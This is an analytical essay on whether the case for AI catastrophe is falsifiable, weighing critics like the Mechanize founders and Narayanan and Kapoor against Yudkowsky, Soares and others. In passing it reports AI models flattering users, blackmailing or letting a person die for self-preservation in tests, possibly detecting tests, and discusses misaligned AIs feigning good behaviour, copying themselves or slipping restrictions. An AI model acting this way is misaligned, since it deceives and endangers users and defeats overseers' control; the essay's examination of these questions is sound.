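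Finally, the founders compare the book to theology. They grant that even a flat-Earther starts from observations, but say the book develops theories about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, supports them with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and ends with a choice between alignment and extinction. The comparison is partly unfair, because anyone who wants to prevent an unprecedented disaster has to reason about something that doesn't exist yet. Physicists did this with the atomic bomb, but they could measure uranium atoms splitting in a laboratory, and the founders complain that the book has no such measurement.

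Two of the essay's complaints conflict. It calls the theory untestable, but it also says that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. The founders could answer that Yudkowsky and Soares keep reinterpreting the theory so that it survives each test. But that would be a criticism of how two people argue, and others could still test the theory.

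### Replies to the essay

S.K. thinks current AI is already stranger than the founders admit. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it on Reddit, behavior that is hard to trace to any ordinary human drive. Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, though its makers hadn't asked it to. According to S.K., its instructions only told it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, and almost no human would respond to them that way.

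S.K. also argues that nobody has caught an AI trying to take over because no current model could survive without people, so a model with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying. If that's right, both sides should expect the lack of takeover attempts so far.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* raised a different objection, that the argument about alien preferences is a red herring because a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous. People want different things, and some of what they want is selfish. This seems right, and it weakens the founders' rereading of the appendix. An AI with human drives, including the drive to blackmail whoever threatens it, isn't very reassuring. But whether its drives are human or alien affects how bad things would get. Human tyrants usually want subjects, so a human-like AI might be more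 likely to rule people than to exterminate them.

Another commenter objected to the demand for experiments. If a dangerous behavior would appear only in very capable AI, its absence today shows little, and people have to rely on reasoning. When researchers do produce the behavior in a weaker model, critics call the experiment artificial, even though its purpose was only to show that the behavior is possible.

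Yudkowsky, in *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, makes a similar point with a parable. A spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme tells people to ignore abstract theories and look at the data, which show that everyone who invested got back 144% of their money two years later. The data are real, but they don't distinguish a good investment from a fraud, because a Ponzi scheme pays out until it collapses. Expecting the payments to continue also requires a theory. But an auditor can expose a Ponzi scheme before it collapses by checking whether it owns anything, so skeptics can fairly ask what the equivalent audit would be for AI.

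These arguments use "unfalsifiable" in four senses, and the charge is much stronger in some of them than in others.

### "No observation could ever count against it"

Most published versions of the case for AI catastrophe are falsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is wrong in its title claim if somebody builds a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and people survive. Carlsmith's argument can also fail, because it has a deadline of 2070.

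Believers could still undermine the test by explaining away good behavior. If a superintelligence behaved well for ten years, they could say it was waiting for a better moment, and they could say the same after fifty. Popper warned against rescuing a theory this way. Believers can avoid this by saying in advance how many years of good behavior would change their minds.

Billions of people living alongside a superintelligence would refute the prediction that it would kill everyone, although nobody would be left to confirm the prediction if it came true.

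### "Nothing could count against it until it's too late"

Barnett made this complaint about MIRI. Barnett reports Yudkowsky's answer as "predicting endpoints is easier than predicting intermediate points" and calls it a cop-out, because forecasts usually get less accurate further into the future.

Other people in the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* thread gave examples where Yudkowsky's answer holds. Scientists can say something useful about the climate in 2100 but not about the weather in two months. Chemists can often predict the stable result of a reaction whose intermediate stages they can barely observe. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is about one in a billion billion. Someone who expects the Gulf Stream to collapse by 2095, most likely around 2050, can be surer whether it will be flowing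 in 2100 than whether it will be flowing in 2040.

Barnett accepted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the path to them, as in chemistry, where people have strong evidence that reactions settle into a stable state. But Barnett saw no comparable evidence that AI leads to one predictable outcome however people develop it, let alone one in which everyone is dead. Another commenter pointed out that predictions about 2100 nearly always come with predictions about 2040 and 2070. Someone who knows the endpoint can usually predict something about what happens in between, though not everything.

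The atom example supports this last point. People trust the prediction about one atom because they have watched huge numbers of similar atoms decay at the predicted rate, and anyone who doubts the half-life can check it within minutes. The endpoint is easy to predict because the theory behind it has passed many earlier tests.

1a3orn made the same demand in the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. If someone prophesied that an asteroid would destroy the world, 1a3orn argued, people would want to know where in the sky to look before they moved into underground bunkers. 1a3orn also asked why anyone would be able to predict the doom and nothing else. Another commenter answered that people didn't wait for proof before taking asteroids seriously. They paid for a detection program, learned that the risk was small, and only then turned to other problems.

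Both commenters have a point, because they are talking about different levels of confidence. Someone may put the chance of catastrophe at 5% because they don't know enough to rule it out, and that doesn't require a precise theory. But anyone who puts it at 99% must have a reason to exclude nearly every other outcome, and that reason should also rule out some things we could observe sooner.

### Only one try

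Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to expect no decisive test in advance. They argue that an AI will at first be too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, but past some point it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, "on the first try". Yampolskiy makes a similar argument on the Lex Fridman podcast. As Koçak and colleagues summarize it, a company can recover from a cybersecurity failure, but humanity can't recover from extinction. Yampolskiy compares guaranteed safety to writing bug-free code for the most complex software ever made, then keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

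The Mechanize founders reply that engineers made cars and planes safer by building them, watching what went wrong and fixing it. They see no sharp line between the time before AI can take over the world and the time after. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they think AI will probably spend a long period with similar, middling power, during which people can find and correct problems. They say this is already happening, since language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone finding a complete solution to alignment.

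Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this reply. They imagine people who try to enslave baby dragons, and argue that it hardly matters whether the dragons grow quickly or slowly, because once grown they will act together and roast their owners. The founders object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. That's true, but the example does show that the argument depends on AI behaving well while it would lose a fight and differently once it would win, and not on a sudden jump in power.

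*AI 2027* describes a patient AI of this kind. But such an AI would have to judge when to act. If many moderately powerful AIs have dangerous goals, a few will probably act too early, perhaps by stealing money or copying themselves to another computer, and people will probably catch them. People who worry about catastrophe can therefore make a prediction about the middle period, unless they think every AI will be both patient and competent from the start.

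### Invisible to science

The lack of a test may be nobody's fault. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what it would take to check the argument scientifically. They start from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their extreme version, virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it far enough. They take no position on whether this is true, or on whether any AI could pursue a goal that far.

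We could test whether a very powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by building one, but if the danger is real, the test might kill everyone. The alternative is a theoretical model. The model can be unrealistic in some ways, but it must include whatever the argument is about. Suppose Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. They can't find out whether Bob is right by using a model in which the Moon stands still, however precise it is.

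Kovarik and colleagues then go through the argument for extinction and work out what a useful model must contain:

- The model's designers must have at least tried to make it resemble reality.
- Ideas such as "human" and "harm" can't be basic building blocks. A model where the AI chooses between two buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of defining harm.
- The AI must be able to take apart or change almost anything in its surroundings.
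- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The AI must have some way around its restrictions, such as manipulating other agents, copying itself, tampering with whatever enforces the restrictions, or using something its designers didn't know about.

The real world meets all these conditions, but nobody can calculate the best strategy for pursuing a goal in it. Experts can do that for toy problems and some kinds of poker, which leave out most of what matters. The paper gives examples of environments that meet some of the conditions, but none is simple enough to solve rigorously. So any model simple enough to analyze may be too simple to be informative, and current science may be unable to determine whether AI extinction is a real danger.

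The paper says only that each condition seems to make a model more complicated, which doesn't prove that no good model exists. It also suggests that researchers may be able to split the question into parts and study each one in a manageable model. For instance, they could study how an AI gets around restrictions without also modeling extinction. The paper gives no reason to think that catastrophe is likely, but it does undermine Andreessen's inference, because a claim can be hard to test for reasons that have nothing to do with the people making it.

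An untestable claim can be true. In about a hundred billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried every distant galaxy out of sight. Those galaxies will still exist, but astronomers living then will have no way to observe them.

### "It fits everything we have seen"

The case for AI catastrophe is largely unfalsifiable, but so is the case against it. A commenter on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, explains this with a dog sitting in a burning room. Some people say that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will die. If someone else says the fire will go out, the next few minutes will test their disagreement. But if that person agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive, neither side has a prediction to test against the other's until the end.

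Kokotajlo made the same argument in the MIRI thread, calling falsifiability "a symmetric two-place relation". On this view, a claim is testable only against a rival that predicts something different. If two theories predict the same events until 2030, those events aren't evidence for one over the other. A skeptic in that position should say that catastrophe seemed unlikely to begin with and that nothing has happened to change that, rather than that catastrophe is unfalsifiable and therefore false.

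The comparison to a burning room assumes that the danger is real. 1a3orn instead compared warnings of AI catastrophe to prophecies of supernatural doom, where people would sensibly ask for a miracle or two before they repented. Kokotajlo replied that people worried about AI had already predicted several things that many doubted, such as AI that acts as an agent and handles many different tasks. But a skeptic can accept all of those predictions and still think that there won't be a catastrophe.

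Bayes' rule is the formula for how much evidence should change a probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that current training methods produce dangerously misaligned AI. If this theory is true, they expect an 80% chance that next year's models will behave well in tests, since even a misaligned model usually does what people ask. If it is false, they expect a 95% chance. Out of 100 possible worlds, the theory is true in 20, and the models behave well in 16 of those. It is false in the other 80, and the models behave well in 76 of those. The models therefore behave well in 92 worlds, and the theory is true in 16 of them, so seeing good behavior should lower this person's estimate from 20% to about 17%.

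If the models behave badly instead, 8 worlds are left and the theory is true in 4 of them, so the probability rises to 50%. Bad behavior therefore raises the estimate by 30 points, while good behavior lowers it by only 3. This difference is fair because the person expected good behavior 92% of the time, so a small drop is much more likely than a big rise, and on average the two cancel out.

Now suppose the person thinks that a misaligned AI would pretend to be good, so that good behavior is 95% likely either way. Then the estimate should stay at 20% whether the AI behaves well or badly. Someone who says good behavior shouldn't lower their confidence in the theory therefore can't count bad behavior as evidence for it.

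So nobody can consistently hold the position that skeptics complain about, in which good behavior means nothing and bad behavior confirms the danger. A concerned person who dismisses a good test result because the AI might be pretending can't treat a bad result on the same test as proof. Likewise, a skeptic who would have dismissed a bad result as contrived can't take comfort from a good one.

### What misbehaving models test

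The cases in the book's appendix are good evidence that companies can't easily train AI to behave reliably as they intend. Nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter people into delusion, but an update made it more flattering, so fixing AI can also introduce new problems.

The same cases are poor evidence about whether AI has alien drives. A model that learned from human writing might blackmail people because humans do, or because it has an inhuman goal that blackmail serves. Both theories predict blackmail, so observing it doesn't help us choose between them. The obsession with spirals is better evidence of alien drives, but it is harmless, so it is weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

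These cases also don't test whether a model would take over if it could, because none of the models could. When researchers invent a situation in which a model can save itself by letting someone die, they learn that it sometimes will, but not how often such situations will arise or whether the model believed this one was real. S.K. thinks the best current models probably know when people are testing them. If so, good results are less reassuring, and in some of the bad ones the model may have been playing a role.

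Cases from 2026 have the same limits unless researchers can use them to tell the two theories apart. That would require finding out whether a model pursues the same unwanted goal in many unrelated situations, whether it does so when it believes nobody is watching, and whether more capable models do it more or less than weaker ones. People concerned about catastrophe should worry less if the behavior became rarer as models improved, even in tests the models didn't recognize as tests, while skeptics should worry more if it became more common and better hidden.

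### "Its believers never change their minds"

The same general theory can look testable or untestable depending on who holds it, so the charge of unfalsifiability can be fair to some people and unfair to others. When Kokotajlo asked in the MIRI thread whether the complaints applied to him too, Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had many times made detailed predictions about the next several years, and Barnett wouldn't call those unfalsifiable. Kokotajlo then pointed out that his views were similar to MIRI's, only less extreme.

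Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who posts as TurnTrout, said that people at MIRI seemed to have become more confident in their theory over the years. He argued that if something they observed had made them more confident, the opposite observation should have made them less so, which would mean the theory was testable. Yet in his experience, people sympathetic to MIRI denied that it was. Someone who works at a heavily empirical AI lab replied that confidence can also come from thinking, as when a mathematician proves a theorem without observing anything new. Turner agreed, and said that his argument was only about empirical evidence.

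Another participant in the thread did offer some predictions, including that people would still have no clear theory of alignment. That prediction could prove false, but many skeptics would agree with it, so its success would do little to show which side is right.

Outsiders should also be careful about judging who has refused to update. With the likelihoods in the example above, a person who starts at 95% should fall only to about 94% after a year of good behavior, which outsiders could easily mistake for a refusal to update. It is better to ask the person beforehand what they expect to see and how far their estimate would move if they saw something else. If they can't name any observation that would lower it, their confidence doesn't depend on new evidence about AI, and other people shouldn't treat it as a summary of the evidence.

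## Do the skeptics' own claims rule anything out?

Skeptics make predictions too, so they should also be able to name an observation that would show they were wrong. The fullest version of their case is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor published two weeks after *AI 2027*. They don't consider themselves AI skeptics, because they compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but they doubt that it will become a superintelligence beyond human control.

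They offer their thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat the technology. Only the description and the prediction can turn out false, so those are the parts to test.

### Four stages between a discovery and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI changes society only after going through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference, gives an example of each:

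1. **Invention.** Researchers find a new method, such as the large language model.
2. **Innovation.** Companies build products with it, such as a code editor that uses AI.
3. **Early adoption.** Individuals work out how to use the products, for instance to make simple apps.
4. **Adaptation.** Organizations, laws and ways of working change to suit the technology. With AI code editors, this might lead to extremely personalized software.

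Early adoption and adaptation make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. Adaptation can take a very long time. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. Faster invention doesn't fix such delays, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They add that harms, like benefits, come from using AI rather than from inventing it, which gives people many chances to step in.

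In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* team that the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval. The users who matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, which can immediately use a new model in their own research.

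In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted a related point in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that someone who wants to attack people with AI doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. For deliberate misuse, they therefore rely on society strengthening its defenses, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, rather than on slow diffusion. So a catastrophe could still happen even if diffusion is as slow as they predict.

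### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that diffusion will be slow rules out AI transforming the whole economy within three years. But the two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now.

Alexander cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI went from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access isn't diffusion, and that we need to know how many people use AI, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up at most 3.5% of work hours. A survey found that most doctors use AI, but the survey counted doctors who use it only to transcribe their notes. The share of doctors who ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year.

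These distinctions are sensible, but someone can always find another one after seeing a number they don't like. Narayanan and Kapoor already use the share of work hours as a measure, so they could say what share, by what year, would change their minds. Alexander would probably object, because he doesn't think hours measure importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a disastrous tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

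### "Almost tautological"

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to clear up misunderstandings. They wrote that the core of their thesis is its account of how technology affects society, not any specific effect AI might have. They called this "a very weak claim" and said many readers find it almost tautological.

A tautology is true whatever happens, so it rules nothing out, and skeptics couldn't use one as evidence against catastrophe. But the thesis is only "almost" a tautology. Narayanan and Kapoor say they stated it because the superintelligence worldview contradicts it, and no possible future contradicts a tautology. If the events of *AI 2027* happened, their account would be false.

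Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that a new breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make readers doubt their views. They apply this rule in both directions, though it sounds like the protection against evidence that skeptics complain about in others. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them became more sympathetic to the idea of AI as normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they might not have understood it. Their theory predicts slow effects even if AI improves quickly, so the speed of improvement is not evidence for or against it. That is consistent, but it means that most AI news doesn't test the theory.

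Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if people achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI improves it further. They don't expect this to produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, which can't remove them by redesigning itself. If recursive self-improvement did lead to AI that overcame those obstacles, they would have lost the main argument.

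### Why they won't describe 2035

The *AI 2027* team often asks what the world will look like in 2027 if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that it would look pretty much as it did in 2025. They decline to give a scenario when pressed about 2035 or 2045.

They have several reasons. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. The future also depends on what people and governments choose to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think some choices could even lead to a world like the one in *AI 2027*. Social effects are also harder to predict than technology. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" made predictions about technology that Narayanan and Kapoor found "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way, as Kokotajlo himself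 acknowledged.

Alexander complains that he couldn't get them to commit to any timeline. They compare the gap between today's AI and whatever comes later to the gap between industrialization and electricity, so he guesses they have 50 to 100 years in mind. Even on that timeline, he thinks people should start preparing. Doctors now wish earlier doctors had been more careful with antibiotics, and city dwellers wish someone had built more houses.

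Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons not to write a detailed story about 2045, but these are weaker reasons not to give a rough probability that AI will escape human control by then, since a person can be very unsure about something and still express that with a number. They reject such numbers because there are no similar past events to base them on and no precise model to derive them from. But policymakers still have to decide how much to spend on the danger, and in doing so they assume something about how likely it is.

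Unlike Yudkowsky, who is confident about where AI leads but not about how it gets there, Narayanan and Kapoor are confident about the next period of AI development and say they don't know what comes after it. Their view is therefore easier to test soon, but even if it is correct, it can't support a very low estimate of the risk of catastrophe over the whole century.

They accept that evidence could settle the question. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that research might tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the matter. On this view, the case for catastrophe is untested but could be falsified. Alexander replies that it is dangerous to set such risks aside while waiting for the evidence. He points to early March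 2020, when some people thought a COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on assumptions that nobody had yet confirmed.

### Can AI out-forecast a team of people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two specific predictions. One is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think human teams are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

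The limit is easiest to see with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. That averages 0.21, the best average anyone can achieve. A human team that says 75% averages 0.2125, so even a perfect AI would beat it by only 0.0025.

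Alexander agrees that there must be a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. He suggests that people in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but superforecasters later beat them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limit they meant isn't fixed by biology, since people forecast better as they get better data and tools. They add that forecasting differs from chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage.

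By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about the prediction. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, humans took the top two places in the spring and an AI came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reported on the first victory for a machine. But with only about fifty questions, luck can make a large difference. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed that the AI that came third in the spring was fortieth partway through the summer contest. The Cup also mostly compares AI systems with individuals, while the prediction is mainly about teams.

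Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) is a better test because it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The humans led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. But these contests also cover subjects other than geopolitics. A typical question from early 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver.

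The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. On ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, the institute found that parity fit the results better than an AI lead did. The best Brier score that *AI forecasting in 2026* gives for a language model in October 2025 was 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

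Some people think even this is too generous to the AI. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, so the model may have been copying the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but copying is a real problem. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench clearly beat the market price. The 527 include the superforecasters' median forecast, so failing to beat the market isn't a weakness specific to AI. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that Metaculus professionals aren't certified superforecasters and that no AI lab has yet accepted the company's invitation to a direct contest.

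The prediction has held so far, since a tie isn't meaningful outperformance. The next year or two should provide the strongest test yet. AI systems have closed a large gap very quickly, and someone extending that trend would expect them to pull well ahead. If they stop at about the level of the best human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor will have correctly predicted a surprising result.

Two problems could spoil the test. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date and no number for "meaningfully", and any lead will be small if forecasting has a low ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that good sports forecasters beat a person who always says 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus professionals beat that person by 0.13 on their own questions, so a low ceiling in sports isn't much evidence of one in geopolitics.

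The other problem is which tools the human team may use. Narayanan and Kapoor say advances in AI can improve the performance of both sides. If the humans can consult the best AI forecaster, they can copy its answers, and no AI could beat them by much. The prediction is testable only if "simple automated tools" excludes the AI the team is competing against.

Success also wouldn't show much about catastrophe. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit even if they are right about irreducible error. This seems correct, because a superintelligence couldn't predict a fair coin toss better than a child but could still be much better at writing software or designing weapons.

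### Can AI talk people into harming themselves?

The other prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. This one matters more for catastrophe, because an AI that could talk people into anything could get them to take physical actions for it.

The most relevant experiment is in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. People earned money for correct answers on an online quiz while chatting with a persuader who tried to steer them toward either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, and people it steered toward wrong answers earned less as a result.

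That counts against the prediction, since losing money is against a person's interests, and companies have released much stronger models since. But the human persuaders weren't trained, and Narayanan and Kapoor specified trained humans. The stakes were also tiny, and it is much easier to persuade someone to accept a wrong quiz answer than to hand over their savings. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a critic, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be. That is premature for forecasting. The evidence on persuasion favors the critic but doesn't settle the question. To settle it, researchers would have to test AI against professional salespeople or fundraisers, with enough money at stake to make people hesitate.

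### "It's never gonna learn about this"

Other skeptics have made bolder claims. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it. By the following year, ordinary chatbots could say that the object would move. A defender could reply that LeCun had by then put the explanation into text. But he had said "never", and the chatbots could also handle versions with different objects.

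In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that listens in on messages between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to imitate the messages without seeing anything they refer to. Then a bear chases one of the islanders, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it had learned only the form of language and not its meaning.

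Chatbots now give reasonable advice about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could reply that their octopus learned from only two people's messages, while a chatbot learns from a large part of the internet, and that useful advice doesn't prove the chatbot understands it. The chatbot may not understand it, but if a system can give all the right answers without understanding, we can no longer use its lack of understanding to predict what it will fail to do, and people who worry about catastrophe care about what AI can do.

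Kapoor and Narayanan wrote more cautiously in mid-2024 that companies might be able to make language models a hundred times or so larger in scale, or might "already be done". Nothing could have proved that wrong. LeCun's claim failed, but that doesn't make theirs better, because he told people what to look for and they learned something when they found it.

### Good scores and good work

When AI passes a test that skeptics expected it to fail, the skeptics often reply that test scores are not the same as real-world competence. Kapoor and Narayanan made this point in the same 2024 post, when discussing a widely read essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, so they didn't invent it after losing an argument.

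Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the answer in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Fable averaged 82% on the real work and Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by humans.

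This supports the skeptics. If benchmark scores captured everything that matters at work, two models with equal scores should not be 17 points apart. But the results don't support the stronger claim that benchmark success means nothing. The two models that lead the benchmarks got most of the way to an employee's standard, and two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. The sample is also small, since it covers office work at only one organization.

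Other tests from 2026 point in the same direction. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

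Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, attribute such results to a growing gap between tasks whose success is easy to check and open-ended ones. They now expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they have started an organization that will, among other things, measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. That makes their view more testable than it was in 2025. Their explanation would be wrong if AI began to do open-ended research as well as it does checkable tasks.

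### Moving the goalposts

People worried about catastrophe often accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, and Kapoor's work on AI research can look like an example. The Japanese company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, a system that carries out research and writes it up without human help. Sakana sent three of the system's papers to reviewers at an academic conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Kapoor responded that peer review isn't a reliable way to judge papers, and he and his colleagues made a harder test.

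Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report from Nature's publisher, describes a test that gave a system built around Claude Opus 4.8 only the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain kind of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing for each. It ran hundreds of experiments, caught its own fabrications and didn't cheat. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to backtrack when a method didn't work, and left much of its time and computing unused. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work 2 and 1 out of 6.

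The original authors might be hard on someone who approached their question differently. An outside expert also thought a system with more guardrails could have avoided some of the mistakes, and Kapoor's team is still improving the system. Even so, the original authors' judgment was a fair replacement for a bad measure. Reviewers were often tired and overworked even before AI systems submitted papers, and they still are. The people who wrote the original papers know the subject well enough to catch errors a reviewer would miss.

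Kapoor and his colleagues made a similar criticism in May 2026, when Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, and that Google hadn't released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it from the internet. But they still counted the result as evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck, which they wouldn't have done if they were only changing their criteria to dismiss new results.

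A skeptic moves the goalposts by replacing a failed prediction with a harder one and staying just as confident as before. LeCun would be refining his view if he said that text teaches models more about objects than he expected, but that they will still struggle to control a robot. He would be moving the goalposts if he dropped the table example and acted as though the robot had been his point all along. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their test with better models. If the original authors give one of those models 5 out of 6, Kapoor's team should say that AI can do that kind of research, and become more worried about recursive self-improvement, before looking for a harder test.

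## Why do some people refuse to argue, and does refusing work?

A skeptic who promises to test the next model is still taking part in the argument. Other people have left it or never joined. They usually give a reason, and most of the reasons have some merit.

### Pascal's mugging

In April 2026 the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for work behind today's AI. Bengio insisted several times that it was wildly irresponsible not to take precautions, because AI might become superhuman and do horrible things. Doctorow didn't answer on stage, but he did a week later in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026). He thought Bengio sounded like Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that people should try to believe in God even if they doubt he exists, because they would risk only a few pleasures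 for the chance of an eternity in heaven.

Pascal's mugging is the same idea with an enormous reward instead of an infinite one. Suppose a stranger asks a passerby for a wallet containing $100 and promises to return tomorrow with $1 trillion. The passerby thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that this is true. A billionth of $1 trillion is $1,000, so handing over the wallet seems to pay, on average, ten times what it costs. If the passerby lowers the chance to one in a trillion, the stranger can raise the promise to $1 quadrillion, and the average is $1,000 again. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains that a bigger promise is less believable, but its size can grow faster than its credibility shrinks.

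The same thing can happen with AI. A one in a billion chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive amounts to eight expected deaths, which is too few to justify reorganizing the world economy. But some people also count everyone who might live later. If that is ten million billion people, the same chance amounts to ten million expected deaths. Removing this tiny risk would then seem better than saving a million people today for certain, and if anyone still objected, advocates could raise the number of future people by assuming that humans will settle more galaxies.

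AISafety.info replies that concerned people don't usually argue this way, because they think disaster is plausible or even probable. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kestin and Soares 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Five percent of 8 billion people is 400 million, not counting future generations, and 1% is 80 million. A skeptic who has a good reason to think the true figure is one in a billion should defend that reason, since the comparison to a mugging adds nothing to it.

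Other skeptics compare the argument to Pascal's wager because they think the 5% estimate is unjustified, since it comes from reasoning about AI and not from a record of similar events. Pascal's wager also works without any evidence about God, and these skeptics don't want governments to write laws on that basis. Pointing out that 5% isn't tiny doesn't answer this objection. The superforecasters' estimate of 1% for Carlsmith's argument helps a little because they do have a forecasting record, although they earned it on questions about much shorter periods.

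One version of the mugging remains even if the risk of catastrophe is 5%. Suppose a researcher's whole career would lower that risk by one in 20,000. The researcher will almost certainly make no difference. Most people who vote or join an army also act for the sake of an unlikely success, and few of them would call that a mugging.

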